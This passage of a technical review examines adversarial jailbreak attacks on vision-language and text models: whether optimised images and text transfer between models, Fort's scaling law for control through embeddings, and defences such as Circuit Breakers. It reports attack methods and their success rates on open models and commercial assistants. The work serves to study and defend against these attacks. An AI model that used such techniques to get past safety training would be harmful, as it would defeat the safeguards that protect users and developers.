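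Every model Schaeffer and colleagues attacked had a weak region that some image could reach, whether or not its language model had gone through safety training. Such regions seem to be common in adapter-based models, even though the images that reach them differ between models. The researchers do not rule out images that work across models, and say limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated attacks.

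### Near-copies of the same model

Schaeffer and colleagues tested models with identical starting weights and slightly different training to find out how similar two models must be for an adversarial image to transfer between them. The scores below are approximate.

| Target model | Score without attack | Score with an image optimised on the original |
|---|---|---|
| The original itself | not given | 87.5% |
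| Trained on additional data | 15% | 40% to 60% |
| Trained for three passes through the data instead of one | 30% | 40% |
| Trained in two stages instead of one | not given | no transfer |

Transfer weakened steadily as training continued, so even an ordinary update can make an adversarial image much less effective. The last row is more surprising. In two-stage training, as with LLaVA, developers first train only the connection between the image encoder and the language model, so the second stage starts with a different connection from the one in single-stage training. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that this connection has a critical role in transfer.

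The attacks transferred strongly only when they targeted eight near-copies at once, which brought the score on a ninth close to the maximum. Even this failed when the ninth was the two-stage model. An outside attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a commercial model.

### From Chameleon to other models

Rando and colleagues also tried the images and texts from their test on unseen requests, with the same 80 requests, on the larger Chameleon-30B and on LLaVA-1.6, a newer adapter-based model.

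| Input optimised on Chameleon-7B | Success on Chameleon-30B | Success on LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.8% |
| Images | 0% | 10.0% |
| Text, best of three versions | 6.3% | 41.3% |

Compared with no attack, the images succeeded on one more request on LLaVA-1.6, and the best text succeeded on 26 more. But results varied between texts, and the one optimised on the most requests succeeded on only 7.5% of requests, slightly below the rate without an attack.

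The zero for Chameleon-30B needs careful interpretation because free-embedding images fail even on Chameleon-7B once its real tokenizer is restored, so they can't be expected to work on another model. Mixture images are a better test. Rando and colleagues optimised one for each of 80 requests, and 38 worked on the unmodified Chameleon-7B but none worked on Chameleon-30B.

Chameleon-30B refused 98.8% of the requests without any attack. Text attacks succeeded on only five of 80 requests and image attacks on none, a gap that chance would match or exceed about 6% of the time. The images therefore did not transfer, but this is weak evidence that text transfers better within the Chameleon family. The difference on LLaVA-1.6 is much clearer, although transfer was harder for images there because they had to pass through an unfamiliar image encoder as well as an unfamiliar language model.

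### The same function in different coordinates

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a geometric explanation for these failures. It distinguishes changes to a model's input, which can transfer, from changes to its internal representation, which usually can't. It proves this for two simple networks that compute the same function in different coordinates.

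The first network turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a vector of H numbers, and multiplies it by fixed weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second network represents the same input as Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is a matrix that rotates vectors without changing their lengths. Its weights are Qᵀw, which compensates for the rotation:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

If an attacker changes any input x by any δ, both networks compute w · φ(x + δ), so the change has the same effect on both.

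Now suppose the attacker leaves the input alone and adds a vector d to the representation. The output of the first network rises by w · d, and the output of the second by

(Qᵀw) · d = w · (Qd)

These two effects are equal for every d only if Qᵀw = w, meaning the rotation leaves the weights unchanged.

For example, in two dimensions, let w = (3, 4) and φ(x) = (1, 2), so that the first network's output is 3 + 8 = 11. A second network, rotated by a quarter turn, has the weights (4, −3) and represents the same input as (2, −1), so its output is also 8 + 3 = 11. The vector of length 1 that most increases the first network's output when added to its representation is (0.6, 0.8), which raises the output by 5. Adding the same vector to the second network's representation changes its output by 4(0.6) − 3(0.8) = 0.

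An input change could also move the first representation from (1, 2) to (1.6, 2.8), the same place as before. The second network would then represent the changed input as (2.8, −1.6), and both outputs would be 16.

### How much of the effect survives

A quarter turn is an extreme case, so Gupta and colleagues calculate what happens when the rotation is random. Let d be the best vector of a given length for the first network, which always points along w. The transfer ratio R is its effect on the second network divided by its effect on the first:

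R = w · (Qw) / |w|² = cos θ

Here θ is the angle between w and Qw. Since Qw is equally likely to point in any direction, R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, so R² is 1/H on average. When H is large, R has nearly a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√H. The average size of such a variable, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation:

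average of |R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

For H = 4,096, the number of vector dimensions in many language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average is 1.2%. In two dimensions it would be 64%, so most of the loss comes from the high number of dimensions.

R is also negative half the time, and the change then pushes the second network's output the wrong way. Under Gupta and colleagues' bound, the chance that R exceeds 10% in either direction is below three in a billion.

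The researchers acknowledge that real models do not compute exactly the same function and that their representations differ by more than a random rotation. The calculation shows that two models can behave identically on every input and still react quite differently to the same internal change. It can't show how often this happens in practice.

### Tests on classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. They optimised a single change to make a classifier mistake 20 images of one class for another class. A change to the pixels worked on other classifiers about as well as on the original, or slightly less well. Changes to the vectors in an inner layer rarely transferred, even when optimised on seven classifiers at once. Changes in the first of the tested layers sometimes transferred a little,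 possibly because the networks had not yet diverged much at that depth.

This result is not very surprising, because nothing in training makes the fiftieth number in one network's inner layer correspond to the fiftieth number in another's. The experiment is useful because it reproduces the pattern Schaeffer and colleagues had found with images, in which the attack worked on the models it was made for but rarely on others, and optimising it on several models at once did not help. Gupta and colleagues also allowed larger changes, which made the attack stronger on the original classifiers but did not improve transfer.

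In the second test, Gupta and colleagues used eight open language models in three groups, with models in each group sharing the same vector length. They optimised soft prompts, which are freely chosen embeddings placed before the request, similar to those Schwinn and colleagues had used. The prompts almost always failed on other models in the same group. But even on the original model, success varied greatly between repeated runs, and Gupta and colleagues say that this limits their conclusions.

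They then ran a text-only attack on 16 adapter-based models from the Prismatic suite. Text optimised on two models worked on the other 14 at rates from 0% to 100%, and it seemed to work better on models with the same language model. Image attacks had mostly failed to transfer in this suite, even between models with the same language model, so text attacks can transfer where image attacks don't, though not reliably.

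### When representations are aligned

If mismatched coordinates block transfer, soft prompts should transfer between models whose coordinates match. To test this, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 closely related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently among these models, often working as successfully as on the original.

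The measurements support the explanation. The average cosine similarity between two models' representations of the same text was above 0.9 for every pair of fine-tuned models, but below 0.05 for independently developed models.

The researchers also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the examples lie relative to one another. Unlike cosine similarity, CKA does not change when one model's representations are rotated relative to the other's. It was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned pairs and ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent pairs. Some independent models may therefore arrange texts in nearly the same pattern but in different coordinates, as in the derivation. This evidence is only suggestive, because CKA can be too high when it is computed from as few as the 100 examples used here.

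Gupta and colleagues mention the hypothesis that different models' representations become more alike as the models grow, which might make attacks on representations transfer more widely. By their derivation, this would help an attacker only if the coordinates also matched; a similar but rotated arrangement would not be enough.

### Why an image might count as an internal change

This explanation doesn't directly apply to images, because pixels are part of the input and, according to the derivation, a change to the input transfers perfectly between models that compute the same function. Gupta and colleagues instead treat text as the real input of an adapter-based model and an image as a disturbance of its internal vectors, but this is an analogy that the proof doesn't cover.

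The analogy works only if two models convert the same adversarial image into vectors that do not correspond to each other. There is some evidence that this happens. The researchers compared how pairs of adapter-based models represented 100 ordinary pictures. No pair was similar just after the projection into the embedding space, but models with the same language model had become highly similar again by the final layer.

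They then skipped the image encoder and the projection, and optimised the projected vectors directly for the language model. These attacks did transfer to other models. In their abstract, they attribute this transfer to alignment just after the projection, which fits poorly with their finding that no pair was aligned there. The more natural reading is that related language models respond similarly to the same vectors, but each model's projection sends an image to a different place. That reading is consistent with the failed transfer to the two-stage model, whose connection had a different starting point.

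Related models may share part of V, the set of embeddings that produce the unwanted output, without sharing the images that lead there. An ordinary photograph produces embeddings with similar meanings across these models, probably because they were all trained on many such photographs. Training does far less to make models encode the unusual patterns in an adversarial image in similar ways.

### Success on commercial assistants

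Several studies nevertheless report successful transfer to commercial systems. Song and colleagues tested JailBound, the probe-guided attack, on three assistants and compared it with earlier methods.

| Input | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.85% | 18.75% | 20.48% |
| Optimised image (earlier method) | 28.45% | 37.98% | 24.46% |
| Picture of readable text (earlier method) | 35.36% | 31.19% | 47.62% |
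| JailBound | 75.24% | 70.06% | 56.55% |

JailBound raised the rate by 36 to 51 points, but it optimises added text as well as the image, and Song and colleagues do not report how well the image alone transfers. On two of the three open models they attacked directly, the text alone had a larger effect than the image alone. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the text raised the rate from 30.72% to 66.21%, and the image raised it to 54.81%. Text may therefore account for much of the transfer to commercial models too. Compared with no attack, the earlier method that relied on an optimised image lowered the rate on GPT-4o, raised it only slightly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and raised it clearly on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

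The totals also combine kinds of request with very different results. For illegal activity, the rate without the attack was 1.03% on all three assistants. JailBound raised it to 49.48% on GPT-4o and 53.61% on Gemini 2.0 Flash but left it unchanged on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's overall figure includes financial advice, where the rate was already 81.44% without the attack and rose to 94.01% with it. The scoring was again based only on refusal phrases, so even the large increases may include some useless answers.

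Gupta and colleagues also discuss a 2025 paper by Hu and colleagues, *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, and classify its attacks as targeted, meaning that each is meant to produce a particular result. Schaeffer and colleagues had a harder aim, which was to find a single image that would make a model comply with any harmful request.

### Pictures that contain the request

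*One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, April 2026) shows how much transfer can depend on readable content. Balakrishnan and Mendapara rendered 1,000 harmful requests as text in images and showed them to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They varied the font size and distorted some of the images. They also used two separate embedding models to measure the distance between each image's embedding and the embedding of the same words as text.

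Attacks succeeded less often as this distance grew. Across the 12 font sizes, the correlation was between −0.71 and −0.93, depending on the model and the measure. These correlations are based on average results for each font size, not on individual requests. Very small text is both far from its source in embedding space and hard to read, so the distance could just be measuring legibility.

The requests succeeded more often as plain text than as pictures on all four models, so the pictures did not expose a weakness that plain text had not. At an ordinary font size, the pictures succeeded in 7.7% of cases on GPT-4o, compared with 35.6% for plain text. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 16.4% and 46.6%.

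Balakrishnan and Mendapara next made small changes to the pixels of distorted pictures to bring the pictures' embeddings closer to those of the words. They did this using four open embedding models, without access to the assistants. The largest gain was 28 points, for blurred pictures on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For each kind of distortion, they chose 50 requests that had worked as plain text but failed as distorted pictures on both GPT-4o and Claude. This selection meant that both models started at 0%, so some of the smaller gains could come from ordinary variation between attempts. The other two models, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B, were not used in the selection. The changes raised the success rate on these models in five of ten comparisons and lowered it in the other five, for an average gain of about 3 points.

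The reasons the attacks failed suggest that legibility explains much of the effect. Claude gave no answer to 39 of the 50 blurred pictures before the change and to 14 afterwards. With very small text, the number of pictures GPT-4o could not read fell from 35 to 10, but it usually refused the requests it could read. Its refusals rose from 10 to 28, and only one attack succeeded.

The best evidence for a separate effect on refusals comes from rotated text, where Claude's refusals fell from 27 to 19. If the two sets of attempts were independent, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in nine. Both sets used the same requests, so comparing them request by request would be more sensitive. GPT-4o judged every model, including itself.

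### What the successful attacks have in common

Differences in grading explain some of the disagreement. Schaeffer and colleagues examined an earlier claim of transfer in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (2024). That paper also counted replies without refusal phrases as successes, and it gave no success rates for the models without an attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent LLaVA the request from the paper's example of a successful transfer, but without any image, the reply was almost identical to the one in the paper. They also saw success rates vary by about 10 points between repeated tests without adversarial images, more than many of the differences in that paper.

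But grading can't explain all of the results. JailBound scored its baselines the same way as its attacks, and on illegal activity two of the assistants went from almost always refusing to refusing about half the time. Some of the attack's effect did transfer, although the added text may have been responsible.

Readable content and a narrower aim explain more of why some adversarial images transfer between models and others do not. Written words have nearly the same meaning for every model that can read them, and a picture that imitates a particular object or sentence can use features that many encoders learn. An image optimised to make one model answer any request has no such shared target, so the optimisation can use peculiarities of that model. Gupta and colleagues discuss these differences and say it is unclear which of them is decisive.

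*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead attributes earlier failures to images that overfit the model used to make them, and reports much better transfer with a different optimisation method. This is compatible with the geometric explanation, since a search can overfit to one model's coordinates when they don't match another's. But it counts against any claim that images can't transfer in principle. Some of the failures may have come from the search method, as with text attacks in 2023.

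The most defensible version of the geometric explanation is therefore the limited claim that an attack transfers to the extent that it relies on something both models share, such as the meaning of words, a language model or closely related training. This claim explains the soft prompts, the near-copies and the readable pictures, but nobody has shown that it predicts which image will transfer to which model.

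Fused models are the largest gap in the evidence. Gupta and colleagues did not test any, although they note that most of the largest commercial models are of this type. They suggest that Chameleon's adversarial images failed to transfer because the two Chameleon models represent images too differently. But a fused model looks up both image codes and words in an embedding table. If two such models use the same codes, an adversarial image gives both the same tokens, and their argument about text seems to imply at least some transfer. Testing their explanation would require a less cautious target than Chameleon-30B, on which even text attacks almost always failed.

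## Measuring how much control an embedding gives

A successful attack proves that one point lies in V, the set of embeddings that produce the unwanted output. It doesn't show how much of the output an embedding can determine, or whether images have any advantage over text beyond containing more numbers. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) is the clearest attempt to measure this control. Fort added freely chosen vectors to the embeddings of a few tokens in small text-only models, then counted how many output tokens these vectors could determine.

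### Output tokens per controlled vector

In each experiment, Fort chose a random string of tokens as the target and optimised the added vectors, which could have any length, until the target was the model's most likely continuation. A random target makes the test strict because the model would be very unlikely to produce it otherwise, and nobody has to judge whether a reply is harmful.

Longer targets were harder to reach. If the attacker controls the vectors at a positions, let t_max be the target length at which the success rate falls to 50%. The proposed scaling law is

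t_max = κ · a

The constant κ is the attack multiplier, the number of output tokens that an attacker can dictate for each position controlled.

A count of bits gives a formula for κ. Each vector has d numbers, each stored with p bits, so the attacker controls a · d · p bits. A target of t tokens from a vocabulary of N entries contains t · log₂N bits. Suppose that determining one output bit takes χ input bits, a quantity that Fort calls the attack resistance. The longest target then satisfies

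a · d · p = χ · t_max · log₂N

Dividing by a and rearranging gives

κ = dp / (χ log₂N)

(Fort writes V for the vocabulary size N.) If two models have the same χ, p and N, κ should be proportional to d.

Pythia-70M, the smallest of a series of open research models, has d = 512, p = 16 and N = 50,304, so log₂N is about 15.6. The measured κ was 24.2, which gives

χ = (512 × 16) / (24.2 × 15.6) ≈ 21.7

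One vector therefore controlled about 24 tokens, and each output bit required about 22 input bits. If each output bit required only one input bit (χ = 1), a single vector would control about 525 tokens.

Fort tested eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters:

| Model | Parameters | d | κ | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
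| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |

The straight line fits well within each model. Fort also weakened the attack by using only a fraction f of the dimensions, or by requiring the same vectors to produce a different target after each of n contexts. The law then becomes t_max = κfa/n, and on Pythia-1.4B the results for different combinations of f, a and n fell close to one line.

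The pattern is looser across models. Fort describes χ as remarkably constant, between about 16 and 25, but only the Pythia models roughly fit this range, and their lowest value is 15.0. Phi-1, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B have vectors of the same size, but their multipliers differ by a factor of three. Pythia-2.8B has larger vectors than Pythia-1.4B but a smaller κ. The number of dimensions clearly matters, but so does something else about the model or its training.

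The meaning of κ is also not entirely clear. Fort defines success as reproducing the whole target, but the captions of the success curves describe the fraction of target tokens that were correct. If the 50% threshold refers to that fraction, half the tokens at t_max are wrong, and κ overstates how much text an attacker can dictate exactly.

Controlled vectors can still affect the output when other tokens separate them from it. On Pythia-70M, inserting up to about 100 random tokens made no visible difference, and after 2,000 tokens one vector still determined about eight output tokens. If image vectors behave the same way, an image near the start of a long conversation could keep some of its influence.

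### Text and free vectors compared in bits

Fort also attacked Pythia-70M with ordinary tokens, trying every token in the vocabulary at each attack position in turn and keeping the best. This took 11.7 attack tokens to dictate one output token, 16.7 to dictate two and 33.4 to dictate four. The weighted average is about 8 attack tokens per output token, or κ = 0.12. Input and output tokens contain the same number of bits, so χ is 1/κ, or about 8.3.

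According to the paper's introduction, the two attacks are within a factor of 2 of each other once the size of the input space is taken into account, but the paper's table gives χ = 21.7 for free vectors and 8.3 for tokens, a factor of 2.6. This error is small compared with the difference that input size is meant to explain. A free vector dictated about 200 times as much output as a token and has about 525 times as many bits.

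This result supports the idea that weakness comes from the number of dimensions an attacker controls, not from the kind of input. Free vectors had the large advantage over text that images had in earlier experiments, even though no image was involved, and most of that advantage disappears when control is measured per bit. Tokens were more efficient per bit, which makes sense because the model had learned from tokens. If continuous inputs were inherently more powerful, they should have been the more efficient ones.

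The match is only tentative support, because the number of useful bits in a vector is uncertain. Fort suspects that models don't use all 16 bits of each number. With about 6 useful bits per number, the two values of χ would be equal, and with 3 their order would reverse. The token search was also simple, and a better one would lower the χ for tokens and widen the gap. The evidence comes from one small model, which is a limited basis for a general explanation.

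If the law held for images, an image would give an attacker far more control than an attack needs. An attacker who wants compliance may only have to determine the first few words of a reply. At Pythia-70M's rate, five tokens would take about a fifth of one vector, and LLaVA's language model receives 576 vectors for each image. The encoder restricts what those vectors can be, but an image could lose much of this control and still determine five tokens.

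Bit counts predict an attack's success less well on Chameleon. At 13 bits per code, an image has 13,312 bits, while the text search by Rando and colleagues had roughly 320. Yet text did better than images when the real tokenizer was in place. Perhaps images can't produce most code sequences, the image search was poor, or extra bits don't help once an input has enough to prevent a refusal. In any case, the number of bits limits what an input could do but doesn't predict what a given search will achieve.

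Other work links dimension to weakness in different ways. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) attributes attacks to models representing more features than they have dimensions, which makes the features overlap, so that a change aimed at one affects others. *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers* (Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay, 2024) found that attacks on text classifiers worked well only on models with the same embedding dimension as the model originally attacked. This finding concerns transfer between models, and it would neither follow from Fort's law nor contradict it.

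### Later measurements on larger models

No direct test of the law on a safety-trained or multimodal model appears to have been published by October 2026. The closest later work, *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025), is about compression. It optimised a single vector so that an unmodified language model, given that vector as input, would reproduce a chosen text. The paper does not present this as an attack, but the experiment is nearly the same as Fort's and covers models with up to 8 billion parameters.

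Some of their texts were random sequences of dictionary words, which a model can't predict well from its knowledge of language. The table gives the number of extra tokens the model got right because of the vector, and the information gain, which is how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text. The last column divides the vector's nominal size, at 16 bits per dimension, by that gain.

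| Model | κ in Fort | Extra tokens in Kuratov and colleagues | Information gain (bits) | Input bits per bit gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 36.2 | 61.3 | 501 | 24.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 70.1 | 76.9 | 630 | 26.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 128.4 | 144.4 | 1,108 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | not tested | 294.9 | 2,265 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not tested | 623.2 | 4,541 | 14.4 |

The token counts are a little higher than Fort's, even though Kuratov and colleagues required 99% accuracy. But dictionary words are easier to produce than random tokens, because the later parts of a long word are fairly predictable. Each token here carries only 7 to 8 bits, about half of what the formula for κ assumes. The last column is therefore the better comparison, and its values are of the same order of magnitude as χ.

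The results support the law in one respect, because capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens, nearly its maximum input length, from 32 vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector, compared with 512 from a single vector.

They also confirm that dimension does not fully explain the differences between models. Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B both have 2,048 dimensions, but a vector controls about twice as much in the Llama model. On passages from books, Pythia-2.8B again did worse than Pythia-1.4B (128 tokens against 160), so Fort's low value for Pythia-2.8B was probably not an accident. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that newer models make better use of their input vectors because they are better trained.

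The amount of control also depends on the model's depth. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) cut models down to their first few layers and briefly retrained them. From a single vector, Qwen3-8B could reproduce 119 tokens of a book with one layer, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. The vector was the same size each time, so a formula that depends on d alone would need a different χ for every depth.

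For multimodal models, the closest measurement uses ordinary pictures. In *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?*, Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, a model that transcribes documents, on pictures of text. They shuffled the passages to prevent guessing. The model transcribed short texts almost perfectly, but as the texts grew longer, its results became erratic and then collapsed. It still failed on texts of more than 15,000 characters when their letters were the same size as those in texts of under 5,000, which suggests a limit on how much the visual tokens can hold.

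When a model transcribes a picture, the picture also dictates thousands of characters of output, but this is not a weakness, because copying is the model's job. Likewise, a high κ does not by itself show a weakness. κ measures how much an input can determine, not whether a safety-trained model would have refused to produce that output.

### What other measures capture

Attack success rate is closer to the practical question because it counts unwanted outputs directly. But it depends on the attack, the requests and the scoring, and a rate of 90% doesn't show whether the attack barely worked or whether a weaker one would have worked too. The choice of disturbance can also affect whether larger models look better or worse. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the rate fell by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in the size of vision models,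 whereas κ mostly rose with size. These results are compatible because the vision study averaged over disturbances such as random noise and masks, while Fort optimised vectors without any limit on their length.

The smallest distortion measures that missing limit. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 image classifiers on the same pictures at four resolutions. For each classifier, they found the smallest mean squared change to the pixel values that fooled it on 90% of pictures. That change generally shrank as resolution rose, so they conclude that attacks become easier in higher dimensions.

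The effect of image resolution depends on how one measures the size of the change. For an undefended classifier built on CLIP, the mean squared change needed on pictures of vegetable seeds fell tenfold, from 1.74 to 0.17 millionths, as resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. The total length of the change is the square root of the product of the mean squared change and the number of pixel values. It doubled, from about 0.15 to 0.29, because the number of values rose 39-fold.

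Some researchers have argued mathematically that high dimension makes such attacks unavoidable, but they assume that the pictures of each class are spread fairly evenly through the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real pictures occupy a tiny part of it, and that this part shrinks as resolution rises. This leaves open whether the cause is geometry or the design of neural networks. A measure of distortion also doesn't show how many different changes would work.

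Tramèr and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, addressed that by counting independent adversarial directions, meaning changes at right angles to each other that each raise the loss by a chosen amount. Let g be the gradient at an input, ε the length of each change and γ the required increase in loss. If the loss is nearly linear, a change r of length ε works when g · r ≥ γ, so the part of g along its direction must be at least γ/ε. The squares of the parts of g along k perpendicular directions can't add up to more than |g|². It follows that

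k · (γ/ε)² ≤ |g|², and so k ≤ (ε|g| / γ)²

With |g| = 2, ε = 3 and γ = 1, there could be up to 36 such directions, if the space has that many dimensions. Doubling the allowed change would quadruple that maximum, given enough dimensions. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the experiments found many such directions, and a large share of them transferred to another model.

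This count reveals more about the shape of V than a single successful attack does, but only near one input and only where the linear approximation holds. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) adapts the count to changes limited per pixel, using the same approximation. The approximation would be useless for the long jumps that Fort allowed, and the evidence there is less precise. Tarasov and colleagues found that different optimisation settings led to vectors for the same text that were far apart and nearly at right angles, and *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) mentions that different random starting points have a similar effect. V seems to be wide in many directions, at least when the unwanted output is a fixed text.

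Researchers could also estimate the probability that a randomly drawn input produces a rare output. Simple sampling works only if the output is not too rare. If none of 1,000 inputs produces it, the true probability is probably below 3 in 1,000, but it could be far lower. A more efficient method draws suspicious inputs more often and gives each one less weight. If one input in a million normally produces the output, and the new sample contains such inputs 10,000 times as often, about one draw in 100 will produce it, and each of those draws is given a weight of 1/10,000.

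This gives a useful estimate of how often accidents happen, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Apertus 1.5 has about 10¹⁵³ possible 30-token sequences, so even if only one in a trillion produced the unwanted output, there would be about 10¹⁴¹ sequences that did. The gap between accidental and deliberate failures is probably even larger for images, because gradient descent quickly finds pictures that nobody would take with a camera.

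### Why attacks give only a lower bound

An attack may fail only because it is weak, so a measured κ is a lower bound on the largest multiplier that any choice of vectors could achieve. Since χ is inversely proportional to κ, a measured χ is an upper bound on the model's true resistance. Similarly, the smallest distortion that a search finds may be larger than the smallest one that would work.

A counting argument puts an upper limit on κ. Each input has only one most likely continuation, so an attacker can't dictate more different targets than there are inputs, and χ can't be much below 1. For Pythia-70M, the true κ is therefore between about 24 and 525. For text, the gap between a χ of 8.3 and the limit of about 1 may largely reflect the limits of the search. The repetition trick in the *Claudini* study suggests that a chat model that copies a long string on request needs little more than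 one input token per output token, so its χ is close to 1.

Better optimisation has greatly raised such figures. Kuratov and colleagues could store 160 tokens in one vector for Pythia-1.4B. Using the same model and passages from the same collection of books, Tarasov and colleagues reached an average of 430 by adding the tokens one at a time, even though they required every token to be right. The average rose to 500 when they also restricted the search to fewer coordinates.

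The argument only works if the successes are real, and accuracy can overstate them if the model is given the correct preceding text at every step. Tarasov and colleagues found vectors with which Llama-3.2-1B predicted 99% of tokens correctly under this test. When the model had to continue from its own output, accuracy fell to 0.2%, because nearly all the errors in the first test were in the first two tokens.

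Results about defences need the same caution. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much computation it takes to bring the success rate of a fixed amount of GCG search against Pythia text classifiers below 10%. A longer search or a different attack might raise the rate again. Testing a search on problems known to have solutions can show how much it tends to miss, but ruling out untried attacks requires a proof.

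Comparisons between models are even less reliable than the individual figures. With their basic method, Tarasov and colleagues stored 430 tokens per vector in Pythia-1.4B and 335 in SmolLM2-1.7B, another small open model. Restricting the search to fewer coordinates raised the figures to 500 and 957, reversing the order. Fort used essentially one optimisation method for all eight models, so the optimiser may account for some of the differences in χ, and perhaps for some of its apparent constancy.

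## Whether weak regions can be closed by training

Developers can learn about V, the set of embeddings that produce the unwanted output, by training a model against one kind of attack and then testing it with another. If the second attack also stops working, the two probably relied on the same part of V. If it still works, the training missed some of V.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compares three versions of the language model Mistral-7B: one with ordinary refusal training, one trained against the text search GCG, and one with the paper's own defence, Circuit Breakers. The table gives the attack success rates for each version.

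| Attack | Refusal training | Training against GCG | Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search (GCG) | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Requests rewritten by another language model (PAIR) | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Optimised embedding vectors | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |

Training against GCG nearly stopped GCG but had little effect on PAIR, so PAIR seems to reach parts of V that this training left open. The comparison is a little rough because the GCG-trained model also differed from the others in its earlier training.

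A defence that stops every attack is harder to interpret. The training may have closed a region that the attacks share, but it may also have damaged the model so badly that it can't answer anyone, or made the search for adversarial images harder without changing V much.

### How Circuit Breakers work

Where ordinary safety training makes a refusal more likely, Circuit Breakers changes the activations that accompany harmful output, so that the model can't carry on producing it even after it has started. The training uses a collection of harmful text, much of it replies without the requests that led to them, and a collection of ordinary conversations. Let h_old be a layer's activations in the original model and h_new its activations in the model under training. The loss is

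c₁ · max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) + c₂ · |h_new − h_old|

The cosine term applies to the harmful text and pushes the new activations to a right angle with the old ones. The distance term applies to the ordinary conversations and keeps their activations where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the cosine term and ends with equal weight on both terms.

For example, if harmful text originally produced the activations (3, 4), keeping them there gives a loss of 1 (before weighting), while moving them to (4, −3) gives a loss of 0. Later layers then receive a vector unlike the one from which they previously produced a harmful answer. CARE, the repair described earlier, removes fixed directions from the activations, whereas Circuit Breakers retrains the weights.

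Circuit Breakers seem to work even after a model has begun to comply. When Zou and colleagues forced Mistral to start its reply by complying, the attack succeeded 95.0% of the time with refusal training and 4.9% with Circuit Breakers. The defence lowered scores on standard tests of ability by less than 1%.

In LLaVA-NeXT, an adapter-based model, the defence reduced compliance by 84% on images with pixel changes of up to 32 levels out of 255. But the defence training for this model included images, so the result can't show whether a defence trained only on text also works on images.

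### A defence trained on text, tested on images

Rando and colleagues tested this by applying Circuit Breakers to Chameleon-7B using text alone, then rerunning their image and text searches on the defended model. Both image searches again used the smooth stand-in for the tokenizer, which allows free-embedding images to be further from the real codes than mixture images can be. For unseen requests, the table gives the best version of each attack.

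| Attack | Original Chameleon | With Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture images, one per request | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| Free-embedding images, one per request | 70.0% | 3.8% |
| Text (GCG), one per request | 63.8% | 10.0% |
| Mixture image, unseen requests | 53.8% | 3.8% |
| Free-embedding image, unseen requests | 72.5% | 10.0% |
| Text (GCG), unseen requests | 50.0% | 5.0% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 81.3% | 5.0% |

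When each input was optimised for its own request, training on text therefore stopped adversarial images at least as well as it stopped adversarial text. If the images had relied on a part of V unrelated to text, more of them should have still worked after the training.

The experiment is better evidence that attacks share a late stage inside the model than that they share a region of input embeddings, because Circuit Breakers trains on harmful output rather than on attacks, and every successful attack has to produce harmful output. An image and a text could enter V at different points and still lead to similar activations a few layers later, where the defence would catch both. The last row of the table fits this explanation, because the defence also stopped the attack that removes the refusal direction, which involves no adversarial input.

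The searches were also poorly suited to the defence. Rando and colleagues kept the same objective as before, which was to make the reply begin by agreeing to the request. Even complete success would only force the opening words, and Circuit Breakers had already withstood that on Mistral. Rando and colleagues don't report a longer attempt to adapt the attacks, for instance with an objective covering the rest of the answer.

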